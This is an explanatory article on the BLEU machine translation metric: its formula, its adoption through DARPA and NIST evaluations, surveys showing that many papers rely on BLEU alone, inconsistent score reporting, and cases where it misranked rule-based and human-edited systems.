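# BLEU and machine translation research: what reliance on one metric does to a field

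## What BLEU measures and how it became the standard

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", is an automatic score for machine translation. A program compares a system's output with one or more human translations of the same text, counts the short word sequences they share, and turns the counts into a number between 0 and 1. A team at IBM introduced the method in 2001, and *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) is its standard description. For about two decades afterwards, nearly every machine translation paper reported a BLEU score, and many offered no other evidence of quality.

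Critics have argued since 2006 that reliance on BLEU steered the field towards systems that scored well on it and away from work whose improvements it could not detect. This can be true only if real improvements in translation sometimes fail to raise the score, and if researchers, funders or reviewers based their decisions on the score anyway. How BLEU is calculated is relevant to the first condition, and the history of its adoption is relevant to the second.

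### Three kinds of translation system

Much of the argument turns on whether BLEU is fair between systems that work in different ways, so the differences need a short explanation.

In rule-based translation, people write the dictionaries and grammar rules by hand. To translate the French "une pomme rouge", a program looks up the three words, identifies "rouge" as an adjective after its noun, and applies a rule that puts the adjective before the noun in English, producing "a red apple". Translation quality depends on how many entries and rules linguists have added, often over decades. Systran, a long-lived commercial product, is the usual example in the BLEU literature.

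Statistical translation, dominant from the early 2000s to about 2015, replaces the hand-written rules with counts from parallel text, which consists of documents in two languages that researchers have aligned sentence by sentence. IBM's pioneers used the bilingual record of the Canadian parliament. In the phrase-based version, a program counts how often "pomme rouge" is matched with "red apple" and stores the pair with a probability. To translate a new sentence, it searches for the most likely combination of stored phrases, using a second model to estimate how natural a sequence of English words is. The output is therefore made up of short word sequences taken from human translations. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with human translations, and several complaints about the metric start from this similarity.

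Neural translation has been the dominant method since about 2016. A neural network, trained end to end on parallel text, converts the source sentence into long lists of numbers and then produces the translation piece by piece, without a table of phrases. Each choice depends on the whole source sentence and the words already produced. The output usually reads well, and its wording can differ a lot from a human translator's. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of general text, now do much of this work.

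### Judging translations before BLEU

In the early 1990s the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (called ARPA for some of those years), ran the main comparative tests of machine translation. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how the tests evolved. The agency was funding three very different research systems. IBM's Candide was statistical and translated French. Pangloss, from three universities, relied on linguistic knowledge and translated Spanish. Dragon Systems' Lingstat mixed the two approaches and translated Japanese. The organisers wanted to evaluate all three by the same measure.

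The organisers' first attempt to evaluate the systems, in 1992, went badly. They had professionals translate English newspaper articles into the source languages, ran the systems on those translations, and gave readers a multiple-choice test on the resulting English. Nobody could tell whether a poor result reflected the system or the professional who had made the foreign version. The organisers also had panels of expert translators grade the output on a scale that the US government used for human translators, which was appealing because the scale existed independently of machine translation. But they struggled to find enough translators who would commit for a week or more, and had even more trouble getting them to agree with one another. They also had to alter the scale because it did not allow for the kinds and numbers of errors that machines made.

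Two ratings that ordinary English speakers could give replaced the panels. For adequacy, a judge reads a professional translation and rates how much of its meaning appears in the machine's version. For fluency, the judge sees only the machine's version and rates how well it reads as English. Both use a five-point scale. In a later American version, adequacy ran from "None" to "All" and fluency from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English".

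For the adequacy judgments, the designers cut the professional translations into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and took care not to favour one type of system. They reasoned that long, clause-sized fragments might favour systems built on grammar, and that short strings that ignored grammatical boundaries might favour statistical ones. BLEU has no comparable safeguard against favouring one approach.

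The January 1994 round took a lot of labour. Three research systems, 13 commercial or institutional ones and a number of human translators produced 500 translations of 60 passages. Thirty evaluators spent a day each on them, making 769 judgments apiece on average and 23,060 in total. The round also required paid professional reference translations and thirty test books, each in its own order. For the next round, that August, the organisers collected five times as many judgments per system. The results were still noisy. White and colleagues found that scores varied with the evaluator, the text, the subject and the order of presentation, and that evaluators in their teens and early twenties skipped items until the organisers imposed a ten-minute break.

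Still, rating fluency and adequacy separately revealed a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. On a scale from 0 to 1, Candide, a statistical system, nearly equalled the best commercial French system on fluency (0.524 against 0.554) but trailed it by much more on adequacy (0.638 against 0.786). Candide wrote fairly good English but left out or distorted more of the meaning than the commercial system did.

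The main problem was that human evaluations could not be run often enough. *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation* (White, 1995) recounts that the agency held four in four years. A research group might change its system every few days and want to know each time whether the change had helped, but no group could hire thirty people for that. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Doddington, 2002) gave the funders' view that human judging was "expensive and time-consuming" and so had never become a powerful tool in translation research.

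### The formula

BLEU is based on n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, with punctuation marks counted as words. Its basic quantity is precision, the share of n-grams in the machine's output that also occur in the human reference translations.

Plain precision is easy to abuse. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of an output consisting of the word "the" seven times. All seven words occur in a reference, so the precision is 7/7. To prevent this, they introduced clipping, which credits an n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference that contains it most often. If that reference contains "the" twice, the precision drops to 2/7.

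The program does this for single words and sequences of two, three and four words. For each length, it adds up the clipped matches over the entire test set and divides by the number of n-grams of that length in the output, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. The IBM team associated single-word matches with adequacy and longer matches with fluency. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Long sequences match much less often than single words, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single-word precision. With the geometric mean, halving any one of the four precisions lowers the score by 16 per cent. If one of them is zero, the whole score is zero, which is one reason BLEU suits whole test sets better than single sentences.

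There remains the problem of omission. Precision looks only at what the system wrote, so a system could raise it by writing little and sticking to safe words. The natural counterweight is recall, the share of the reference that the output reproduces. With several references that is hard to define, because no good translation reproduces all of them at once. BLEU has a brevity penalty in its place. Let c be the length of the machine's output and r the length of the reference closest to it (summed, in both cases, over the test set). Then:

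BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

An output five per cent shorter than the reference translation loses about five per cent of its score. Many papers multiply the score by 100, so 0.42 appears as 42 and an improvement of 0.01 is called "one BLEU point".

### One sentence scored by hand

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) uses the example of a news sentence about a man named Orejuela being taken to a plane. Four human translators agreed on the facts but used surprisingly few of the same words. In one version he appeared calm "while being escorted to the plane"; in another he "seemed quite calm as he was being led" there. The machine translation began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ended with "which will to Miami, Florida". It lacks a subject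 at the start and a verb after "will".

With its three punctuation marks the output has 18 tokens. Ignoring capital letters, the matches are these:

| Length | What matches | Count | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything except "when", "taken" and one comma | 15 of 18 | 0.83 |
| 2 | "appeared calm", "he was", "to the", "the American", "American plane", "which will", "to Miami", "Miami ,", ", Florida", "Florida ." | 10 of 17 | 0.59 |
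| 3 | "to the American", "the American plane", "to Miami ,", "Miami , Florida", ", Florida ." | 5 of 16 | 0.31 |
| 4 | "to the American plane", "to Miami , Florida", "Miami , Florida ." | 3 of 15 | 0.20 |

The machine's output has two commas, but clipping counts only one as a match because no reference has more than one. The output and the closest reference are both 18 tokens long, so there is no length penalty. The score is the fourth root of 0.83 × 0.59 × 0.31 × 0.20, or about 0.42.

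A competent person might instead write, "Orejuela looked relaxed while they took him to the US aircraft bound for Miami, Florida." This translation is complete and grammatical, and it means the same as the references. Against the same four references, it matches 9 of 17 single tokens, 5 of 16 pairs, 2 of 15 triples and 1 of 14 sequences of four. It is also one token shorter than the closest reference, which lowers its score by another six per cent. It scores about 0.19, less than half the score of the broken sentence. "Looked relaxed" gets no credit for matching "appeared calm" because BLEU counts a synonym only if one of the reference translators happened to use it.

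The choice of references affects the score just as much. The machine's sentence scores 0.37 against only the first of the four human translations, but 0.16 against only the fourth, whose translator wrote "seemed" instead of "appeared" and put "in" rather than a comma before "Florida".

Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that a translation can be split between any two neighbouring words that don't match the reference as a pair, and the pieces reordered, without lowering the score. Here that leaves eight blocks, which can be arranged in 40,320 orders, each scoring at least as well as the original. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Replacing the unmatched words "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" would not change the score. Some longer sentences in the same test had more than 10 to the power of 73 such rearrangements.

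These critics knew that no translation system shuffles its output at random, and they called their argument theoretical. A single sentence is also weak evidence, because BLEU's designers meant it for hundreds of sentences at a time, over which lucky and unlucky word choices tend to even out. But when two systems are compared, these choices even out only if both systems stray from the references in roughly the same way. That is probably true of two versions of one phrase-based system, but it may well not be true of a phrase-based system and a rule-based one, whose wording comes from a lexicographer's dictionary.

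### The evidence that it worked

Papineni and colleagues at IBM checked BLEU against human judgment using about 500 sentences of Chinese news, translated into English by three commercial systems and two human translators, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Two groups of ten people rated a sample of the translations on a five-point scale. One group consisted of native English speakers who knew no Chinese and rated only how well the text read. The other consisted of bilingual native Chinese speakers living in the United States. None of the raters was a professional translator. Across the five sets of translations, BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the bilingual group, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

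Those figures greatly helped BLEU's reputation, but they rest on five data points. The three machines scored roughly 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the two humans 0.19 and 0.26. With such a gap between the machines and the humans, almost any measure that can tell a human translator from a commercial system of 2001 will correlate strongly with human opinion. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether BLEU can separate two good systems, or two systems of different design.

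The team had a modest aim and chose the name "understudy" deliberately. BLEU was to stand in for skilled human judges when developers needed quick or frequent evaluations, so that developers could weed out bad ideas day by day.

Doddington, writing for the US standards institute NIST, checked BLEU more broadly, using the French, Spanish and Japanese tests of 1994 and a new Chinese test of 2001, all of which had human ratings. For machine translations, BLEU's correlation with those ratings was above 0.9 in every comparison except the fluency of the Japanese systems. Doddington thought those systems were too similar in quality for the ratings to spread out. His results support BLEU considerably more strongly than the original five points did, and they cover several languages.

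He also found that BLEU agreed much less well with human ratings when the task was to rank professional translators against one another. He suggested that this was because professionals differ in subtler ways. By his account, the human translators varied about as much in quality as the machines did, so a narrow range of quality, the likely reason in the Japanese case, does not explain the result. There was thus already a sign in 2002 that n-gram matching becomes less reliable when translations are good. This mattered little at the time because machine output was far below that level.

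Another limit of the Chinese test attracted less notice. It included six commercial systems and nine from research groups, but human judges had rated only the commercial ones. The Chinese validation therefore covered none of the research systems whose progress BLEU would soon be used to track.

### Why the field adopted it so fast

Researchers already wanted something like BLEU when it appeared. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, Liberman (2010) traced the research culture behind that demand to two attacks by John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 a committee under Pierce persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition, comparing its practitioners to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built elaborate systems but learned nothing from them that anyone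 else could use.

Jelinek's group at IBM fixed the training data, the test data and an automatically computed measure in advance, and then compared methods. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted this approach for a new DARPA speech programme and extended it to competition between research groups. It became known as the common task method. Some researchers grumbled that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But newcomers could enter the field easily because the task and data were ready for them, and funders could defend their budgets with a steady record of small improvements, even when there was no product to show. Church and Hestness (2019) wrote in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at that time.

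The practice was less universal than it later seemed. In 1996, five years before BLEU, *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)* reported that the European Commission had rejected a similar scheme after looking at its cost. The paper also remarked that tying American funding to metrics had probably made researchers willing to pursue whatever methods scored well, regardless of theory. Some of what critics later blamed on BLEU was thus already a habit of the field.

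The common task method suited speech recognition because a recording has more or less one correct transcript, so a program can count the wrong words. Translation was harder to score automatically because a sentence has many correct translations. DARPA's translation tests of the 1990s had shared data and competing teams, but they still relied on human judges because they lacked an automatic score.

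BLEU came at a convenient moment, as DARPA was starting TIDES. The programme aimed to make foreign-language news usable by English speakers, with Chinese and Arabic as the main languages. In the slides *Machine Translation in TIDES* (Knight, Levin and colleagues, 2001), its planning committee for translation listed what it wanted from a metric. Among other things, the metric should encourage researchers to "hill climb" on a number, meaning to make one small change after another and keep those that raise it. The committee proposed BLEU and noted in its favour that there was "no easy way to 'beat the system'". Salim Roukos of IBM, one of the committee's five members, was one of BLEU's inventors. The committee also planned human scoring, to establish how well the automatic scores correlated with human judgments.

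IBM presented BLEU at a meeting of DARPA's TIDES programme in July 2001. According to Doddington, DARPA was so impressed by the correlations between BLEU scores and human judgments that it commissioned scoring software from NIST, which became the primary measure used in TIDES translation research.

NIST's 2002 plan for the first full evaluation shows how much easier it had become for research groups to have their systems evaluated. Anyone could take part for free if they attended a workshop afterwards. NIST would e-mail about a hundred news stories per language on 10 June, and teams had until the morning of 14 June to return their translations. An automatic service would score them and usually send back the results within minutes. Human judgments of adequacy and fluency would follow at the workshop in late July. Teams could also download the scoring program and use it for their own purposes,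 with only a source text and one reference translation. In a footnote, NIST raised the possibility of dropping the human judges altogether from later evaluations "if that proves adequate".

The score in that program was actually a variant of BLEU. Doddington had replaced the geometric mean with an arithmetic one, softened the penalty for slightly short output, and given more weight to rare, informative n-grams than to common ones. On his data, the variant agreed better than BLEU with adequacy ratings in all four tests, but with fluency ratings only for Chinese. IBM's original formula still became the standard. Callison-Burch and colleagues discussed the BLEU ranking from the 2005 evaluation, which put the entry that human judges liked best in sixth place. Accuracy alone does not explain BLEU's success, since a version that tracked meaning somewhat better had been freely available almost from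 the beginning, and a score is more useful to researchers when everyone else reports it too.

Pressure from funders helped make BLEU the standard. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in language processing about how their field had changed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. One recalled that DARPA used to fund wild ideas that might be a breakthrough, but that under Anthony Tether, director from 2001, the attitude became "show me the metrics". This is one person's memory, and the interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the change was for the worse. Several credited shared measurement with bringing people together and clearing out elegant methods that did not work.

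Researchers soon tried BLEU outside translation. In *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics*, Lin and Hovy (2003) applied the same idea to automatic summaries. They found that simple counts of shared single words agreed well with human judgments, whereas BLEU applied directly did not always give good results. Translation researchers relied on BLEU more readily. Callison-Burch and colleagues reported in 2006 that conference papers routinely claimed better translations based on a higher BLEU score, without showing a single example, and that developers were setting their systems' internal weights to raise the score.

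The systems themselves also changed between 2001 and 2005. The planning slides of 2001 listed seven translation projects in TIDES, including two that transferred grammatical structure from one language to another and one that translated through an abstract representation of meaning. Callison-Burch and colleagues examined seven Arabic entries from the 2005 evaluation. One used human helpers, and the other six were all phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same parallel text. BLEU may have contributed to this change. But the 2001 slides also listed faster computers, a growing supply of bilingual text online and "lots of new ideas in data-driven MT research", any of which could have pushed the field in the same direction without BLEU.

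## How many papers relied on BLEU alone

Callison-Burch and colleagues criticised the reliance on BLEU in 2006 but gave no figures for it. Marie, Fujita and Rubino made the first large count in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), and their count is the best evidence that researchers relied on BLEU as heavily as the critics say.

The three researchers searched the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020 for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title, and kept the 769 that compared at least two systems. They recorded by hand which automatic metrics each paper used, whether people judged the translations, and whether anyone tested if the differences in score could be due to chance. They also recorded whether the paper used SacreBLEU, a standard scoring program, and whether it compared its scores with numbers copied from earlier work. If it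 did copy scores, they checked whether all the systems had used exactly the same data.

The annotators were mostly lenient. They marked a paper "yes" for significance testing if it tested one comparison, even if it left ten others untested. But they ignored any metric or human evaluation that covered only one aspect of translation, such as pronouns. A paper that carefully tested pronoun translation could therefore count as relying on BLEU alone, so the figures somewhat overstate how often researchers had no other evidence.

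BLEU appeared in 98.8 per cent of the papers, and this share hardly changed over the decade. Early on, researchers often also reported TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, or METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms, but later they mostly stopped. Over the whole period, 74.3 per cent of papers used BLEU with no other metric and no human evaluation. For 2019 and 2020, the figure was 82.1 per cent.

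*A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) found a similar share in benchmark results, with BLEU the only metric in 80.2 per cent of the cases where it appeared. That count also included tasks such as summarisation and question answering.

Marie and colleagues counted 108 alternative metrics proposed in the same decade, all presented as better than BLEU. Most came from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs shared tasks that compare systems and metrics with human judgments. The annotators found that 89 per cent of the new metrics were used in no conference paper on translation except the one that proposed them. Only RIBES and chrF appeared in more than two papers. Like BLEU, chrF measures overlap, but it compares sequences of characters instead of words. No field could use all 108 metrics, but it is surprising that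 not even one or two were routinely reported alongside BLEU.

### A wrong winner in Japanese–English

Marie and colleagues rescored the news translations that teams had submitted to WMT in 2020 to show what a second metric could add. For Japanese to English, BLEU ranked the NiuTrans system first with 26.6 points and the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system second with 25.5. Most papers would treat a lead of 1.1 points as clear evidence of a better system. The two were almost level on chrF, with Tohoku ahead by 0.536 to 0.535. WMT's human judges also ranked Tohoku first.

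The Chinese–English results were similar. A system called Volctrans scored highest with human judges and on chrF, but on BLEU it was 0.3 points behind the leader and tied for third. Marie and colleagues chose these cases to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate how often BLEU misleads. Still, a paper that compared the two Japanese–English systems by BLEU alone would have named the wrong winner, and its readers could not have noticed the error.

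A significance test would not have caught the mistake, because it doesn't check whether the metric rewards the right things. The usual test, the paired bootstrap, builds many new test sets, often a thousand, each the same size as the original, by drawing sentences from it at random with repeats allowed. It then scores both systems on every set. If one system wins nearly every time, its lead probably doesn't depend on which sentences were in the original set. NiuTrans's lead in BLEU passed this test, while the difference in chrF did not.

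A single sentence can cause a large difference in BLEU, though. In another experiment, Marie and colleagues replaced the last sentence of the Tohoku output with one token repeated 10,000 times, as a faulty system might. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because the output contained thousands of tokens that matched nothing. The bootstrap test showed no significant difference between the two versions, which were identical in every other sentence. Over a third of the random sets would leave out the damaged sentence, and on those the versions tie. Anyone who looked only at the 6.8-point gap would have concluded that the versions differed hugely in quality.

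Most researchers compared systems by the size of the gap between their BLEU scores. The share of papers that included significance testing peaked at 65 per cent in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

### Scores copied from other papers

Before 2015, researchers rarely compared their own scores with scores copied from other papers. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 per cent of papers did so. Copying a score saves researchers from rebuilding the other system, but it usually rules out a significance test because that system's translations are not available. The comparison is also valid only if both teams calculated BLEU in the same way.

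*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) showed that papers often computed BLEU in different ways. The main cause was tokenisation, the step that splits a text into the units BLEU counts. If a program splits "rich-text" at the hyphen, a correct translation gets several matching tokens instead of one, and a half-correct translation gets some credit instead of none. Post scored the output of one German–English system under several common schemes and got results from 31.2 to 33.0. The gap averaged about one point across twelve language directions, which was larger than the improvement many papers reported.

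The number of reference translations also affects the score. One English–Finnish system scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two. The popular English–German test set of 2014 exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers didn't know this. Post also tried to work out how seven well-known papers had calculated their scores. He could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

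Marie and colleagues repeated the exercise with the Chinese–English output of Volctrans. They processed the output and the reference translation in the same way each time, and did not change a word of the translation:

| Processing before scoring | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 0.653 |
| Everything in lower case | 38.2 | 0.664 |
| Punctuation standardised | 37.8 | 0.657 |
| Tokenised | 37.1 | 0.653 |
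| Tokenised, punctuation standardised | 38.5 | 0.659 |
| The same, with more aggressive splitting | 39.5 | 0.659 |

A team that copied the 36.6 from an earlier paper and scored its own output by the method in the last row could report a 2.9-point gain without improving anything.

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU. He took the idea from research on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, where scores had been comparable for decades because everyone used the same scoring program. Users give SacreBLEU their system's plain output. The program downloads the reference translations itself, so users cannot alter them, and splits both texts by WMT's rules. It then prints the score with a short line recording the settings, such as the test set, the number of references, the treatment of capital letters and the program version. Researchers can compare scores that carry the same line.

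SacreBLEU spread gradually. Marie and colleagues found that by 2020 it was still far from standard, even among papers that copied scores. Some researchers used it but left out the line listing its settings, and others compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from different tools. For *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024), Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez examined 345 translation papers from 2020 to 2023 and found references to SacreBLEU in 183. In 122 papers they could not tell how the score was computed. Text generation more broadly has the same problem. According to *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), 63.6 per cent of the papers that used BLEU gave no implementation details. Marie had by then made a similar complaint in The Kaitchup's *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* about published evaluations of large models, including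 GPT-3 and the speech system Whisper.

SacreBLEU also can't make scores comparable when the systems learned from different data. Researchers often drop very long sentences from the training text, but this is so routine that few papers mention it. Marie and colleagues trained the same English–German system several times with different cut-offs. Its BLEU score was 30.9 with a limit of 120 tokens and 26.6 with a limit of 60. Yet 38.5 per cent of papers in 2019 and 2020 claimed that one method was better than another when the data differed.

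In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers, or 17.4 per cent, relied only on BLEU, copied some of the scores, didn't use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems with different data. The published evidence cannot support their conclusions, though the conclusions may still be true. Libovicky (2021), in *Machine Translation Weekly 85*, fairly points out that the annotators read only the papers, and that many teams also publish code in which a determined reader could find the missing details.

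### Why researchers kept using it

Marie and colleagues suggested that researchers wanted to compare their results with earlier work and felt they knew what a difference in BLEU meant. A gain of one BLEU point seemed meaningful, whereas few people had a sense of how much 0.01 in chrF mattered. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, a 2026 thesis, adds that because nearly everyone reported BLEU, the scores form a historical record of progress. That record is much less reliable than it looks because the scores were calculated in incompatible ways, but it is understandable that researchers wanted to be part of it.

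Reviewers added to the pressure to rely on BLEU. In a public collection of reviews from a 2017 conference, Marie and colleagues found one reviewer who was "rather suspicious" because a paper gave METEOR scores "and no BLEU". They also wrote that reviewers sometimes asked authors to remove other metrics.

In *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?* (2020), published a year before the count, Ehud Reiter, who studies text generation and its evaluation, considered two answers, the first of them scientific. His earlier review had collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers, and no newer metric had such a record, so researchers might reasonably prefer a tool whose strengths and weaknesses they knew. But Reiter did not believe this was the reason, because many researchers used BLEU where the evidence was against it, as in German–English translation. He also pointed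 out that ROUGE, the standard overlap metric for summaries, was just as dominant on much weaker evidence.

Reiter's other answer was that researchers wanted a way to keep score. They were competing to publish systems that did one per cent better on a data set, and they accepted the scoring rule as given, as players of a computer game do. On this view, the first plausible metric for a task becomes permanent because established researchers have spent years learning it and resist a new one. Reiter suspected there was "a lot of truth" in this but had not tested it.

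A less cynical explanation also fits the facts. Even a researcher who cares about quality and thinks chrF is the better metric has good reason to report BLEU if reviewers will ask for it and earlier papers include no other metric.

Comparability and the demands of reviewers can't explain why so many papers reported only BLEU. SacreBLEU also calculates chrF if the user changes one option, so by 2019 adding a second score took almost no work. Libovicky had an explanation that fits better, as he thought researchers had imitated the papers that founded neural translation. The first of those, in 2014 and 2015, were meant only to show that a new kind of network could translate about as well as existing systems, and a few BLEU scores were enough for that. The next few introduced techniques with gains so large that they were convincing without a significance test. Later authors copied this thin style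 of evaluation for much smaller gains. The timing supports him, since significance testing declined sharply just as neural translation took over. But reliance on BLEU alone was already common by then, so imitation can explain why the habit got worse but not how it began.

Researchers working on less common languages have a better reason to rely on BLEU. Cavalin and colleagues point out that the newer neural metrics work for about 100 of almost 7,000 languages. For the rest, BLEU and chrF are often the only automatic metrics available.

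### Metric use since 2020

Marie and colleagues promised to update their annotations regularly, but no later edition seems to have appeared. No one seems to have published a direct count of BLEU-only papers for the years since, though other surveys allow a partial answer.

Of the 345 papers that Cavalin and colleagues examined, again 98.8 per cent used BLEU. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings to score translations, came second at 10.4 per cent, and chrF was used in a little over 8 per cent. Even if no paper used more than one of the alternatives, these figures imply that at least half of the papers had BLEU as their only automatic metric. The sample slightly favours BLEU because the team included "BLEU" among the words it searched for in titles. It also pools four years in which COMET was new, so it is a poor guide to which metrics papers were using by 2023.

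The most recent survey is larger and less exact. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used several language models to extract evaluation details from conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and had researchers check a sample. About 850 of the papers dealt with translation, and 81.5 per cent of these reported BLEU. Among papers about translation alone, the figure was 87.4 per cent. COMET has been the second most common metric every year since 2022. Evaluation by prompting a large language model, which spread quickly in other areas of text generation, was rare in translation papers until 2025.

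The difference between 98.8 and 81.5 per cent may not mean that BLEU's use declined, because the two surveys chose their papers differently and the newer one includes work in which translation was a side task. An average over six years could also hide a steeper fall at the end. The ranking of metrics is more reliable, and BLEU was still first in 2025. Yang and colleagues found that across text generation, researchers typically add newer metrics to the old ones rather than replace them. So BLEU is still widely used in translation papers, but it is much less often the only metric. No survey has established which score researchers trust when BLEU and COMET disagree.

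Human evaluation is still uncommon. Yang and colleagues found it in 26 per cent of translation papers, about half the rate in comparable work on other kinds of text generation. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) manually reviewed the 2025 papers from three major conferences. Of the 81 papers that needed human judges, 55 (68 per cent) had no human evaluation. Marie and colleagues had put the figure above 90 per cent, but some of the improvement comes from looser criteria, since Zouhar and Kocmi accepted small studies and checks of a single kind of error. They attribute the lack of human evaluation to the effort of setting it up and to a high level of trust in automatic metrics, which they consider misplaced.

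## Rule-based and human-aided systems that BLEU ranked too low

In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues were the first to argue at length that translation researchers relied too heavily on BLEU. They claimed that a higher score doesn't guarantee a better translation, and that a translation can get much better without a higher score. If the second claim is true, researchers who trusted BLEU may have given up on good systems.

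The argument that a higher BLEU score is not sufficient for a better translation starts from the shuffled sentence about Orejuela's flight to Miami. A sentence of k tokens with b matching pairs can be split into k − b blocks by dividing it wherever two adjacent tokens don't form a matching pair. Reordering the blocks never lowers the score, because every matching sequence lies inside a block. There are (k − b)! possible orders, which for the Orejuela sentence is (18 − 10)! = 40,320.

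By the same formula, the argument is weaker for translations that are closer to a reference. As more of their word pairs match, they have fewer blocks to shuffle, and a perfect copy has only one. Long, poor translations, which were common in 2005, can be shuffled in the most ways.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also replaced the matching n-grams with different ones. BLEU accepts n-grams from any of the four reference translations, so a different sentence can reach the same number of matches by mixing pieces of all four. They assembled a string that begins "was being led to the calm as he was would take" and gets the same score as the machine's output. They still needed actual cases to show that BLEU also misjudges the output of real systems.

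### The human-edited entry of 2005

The first case came from NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, where the entry that human judges rated highest ranked sixth by BLEU. Two judges rated each sentence for adequacy and fluency on five-point scales, without seeing the Arabic.

One sentence in the test reported that an Iranian named Kharazi would boycott a conference. The system in second place by BLEU produced "Kharazi's statements to the conference because of the Jordanian King Abdullah II", which has no verb and loses the boycott. The judges' favourite had "Kharrazi will not attend the conference", which is correct but doesn't match the "would boycott" of the reference. The number of matches was similar:

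| | Single tokens | Pairs | Triples | Fours | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second by BLEU | 27 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| First by human judgment | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |

Leaving the length penalty aside, these counts give BLEU scores of roughly 0.59 for the bad sentence and 0.57 for the good one.

Callison-Burch and colleagues measured how well BLEU predicted judges' ratings of seven entries. They used R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line relationship with BLEU accounts for. R² was 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency. When they left out the entry the judges rated highest, it rose to 0.87 for adequacy and 0.742 for fluency.

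For that entry, however, English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. Callison-Burch, one of the critics, had written the description of the system, so he also had a stake in it. The other six entries were fully automatic and much alike, and BLEU ranked them fairly well. With only seven data points, one unusual entry can sharply lower a correlation, so the drop from 0.87 to 0.14 is weak evidence of how often BLEU fails.

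The result is still awkward for BLEU. Human editing is an obvious way to improve a machine translation, and here it produced the text that judges liked best, but anyone comparing the entries by BLEU alone would have preferred five others.

### Systran against two statistical systems

For a stronger test, with a fully automatic system that worked differently, Callison-Burch and colleagues ran their own comparison. They tested the rule-based Systran against two phrase-based statistical systems on French–English text from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained the better statistical system on all the parallel text they had, 14 to 15 million words in each language. For the other, they trained several systems on smaller portions and picked one whose BLEU score was close to Systran's but higher. That system was trained on 1/64 of the text, fewer than 240,000 words per language.

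If BLEU were fair to both kinds of system, judges would have found Systran and the statistical system trained on little data about equally good. Three judges rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied. Callison-Burch and colleagues published the ratings as a plot without exact figures, and wrote that BLEU "vastly underestimates" Systran's quality.

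The statistical systems had an advantage in this test because they had learned from parliamentary speeches and were tested on more of them, with the parliament's own translations as references. Such a system learns to translate "Monsieur le Président" as "Mr President". A general dictionary might offer "Mr Chairman", which is just as clear but matches the reference less closely. Systran's low score could therefore reflect its unfamiliarity with parliamentary text as well as a bias in BLEU against rule-based translation.

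*Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reported data that could separate these explanations. Philipp Koehn, one of the three critics, organised that year's WMT shared task with Christof Monz. Fourteen teams took part, most with phrase-based statistical systems trained on the parliamentary text. Systran entered its commercial product without adapting it. The organisers tested every system on parliamentary speeches and, without warning the teams beforehand, on 29 political and economic editorials.

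Participants and other volunteers spent about 180 hours judging the output. They saw five anonymous translations of a sentence at a time and never judged their own institution's work. Most of them had no obvious reason to favour Systran, which placed as follows:

| Direction | Speeches, by BLEU | Speeches, by adequacy | Editorials, by BLEU | Editorials, by adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English (10 systems) | 10th | 9th | 9th | 3rd |
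| German–English (10 systems) | 10th | 9th | 8th | 1st |
| English–French (7 systems) | 7th | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| English–German (7 systems) | 7th | 6th | 2nd | 1st |

On the speeches, BLEU ranked Systran last every time, but the judges didn't rank it much higher, except in English–French. With enough text of the right kind, most of the statistical systems were at least as good. BLEU's error is clearer in the gaps between systems' scores. In French–English, the University of Valencia's statistical system had a BLEU score of 24.1 to Systran's 21.4, but its average adequacy score was 0.68 lower on a five-point scale. The same reversal occurred in both directions between German and English.

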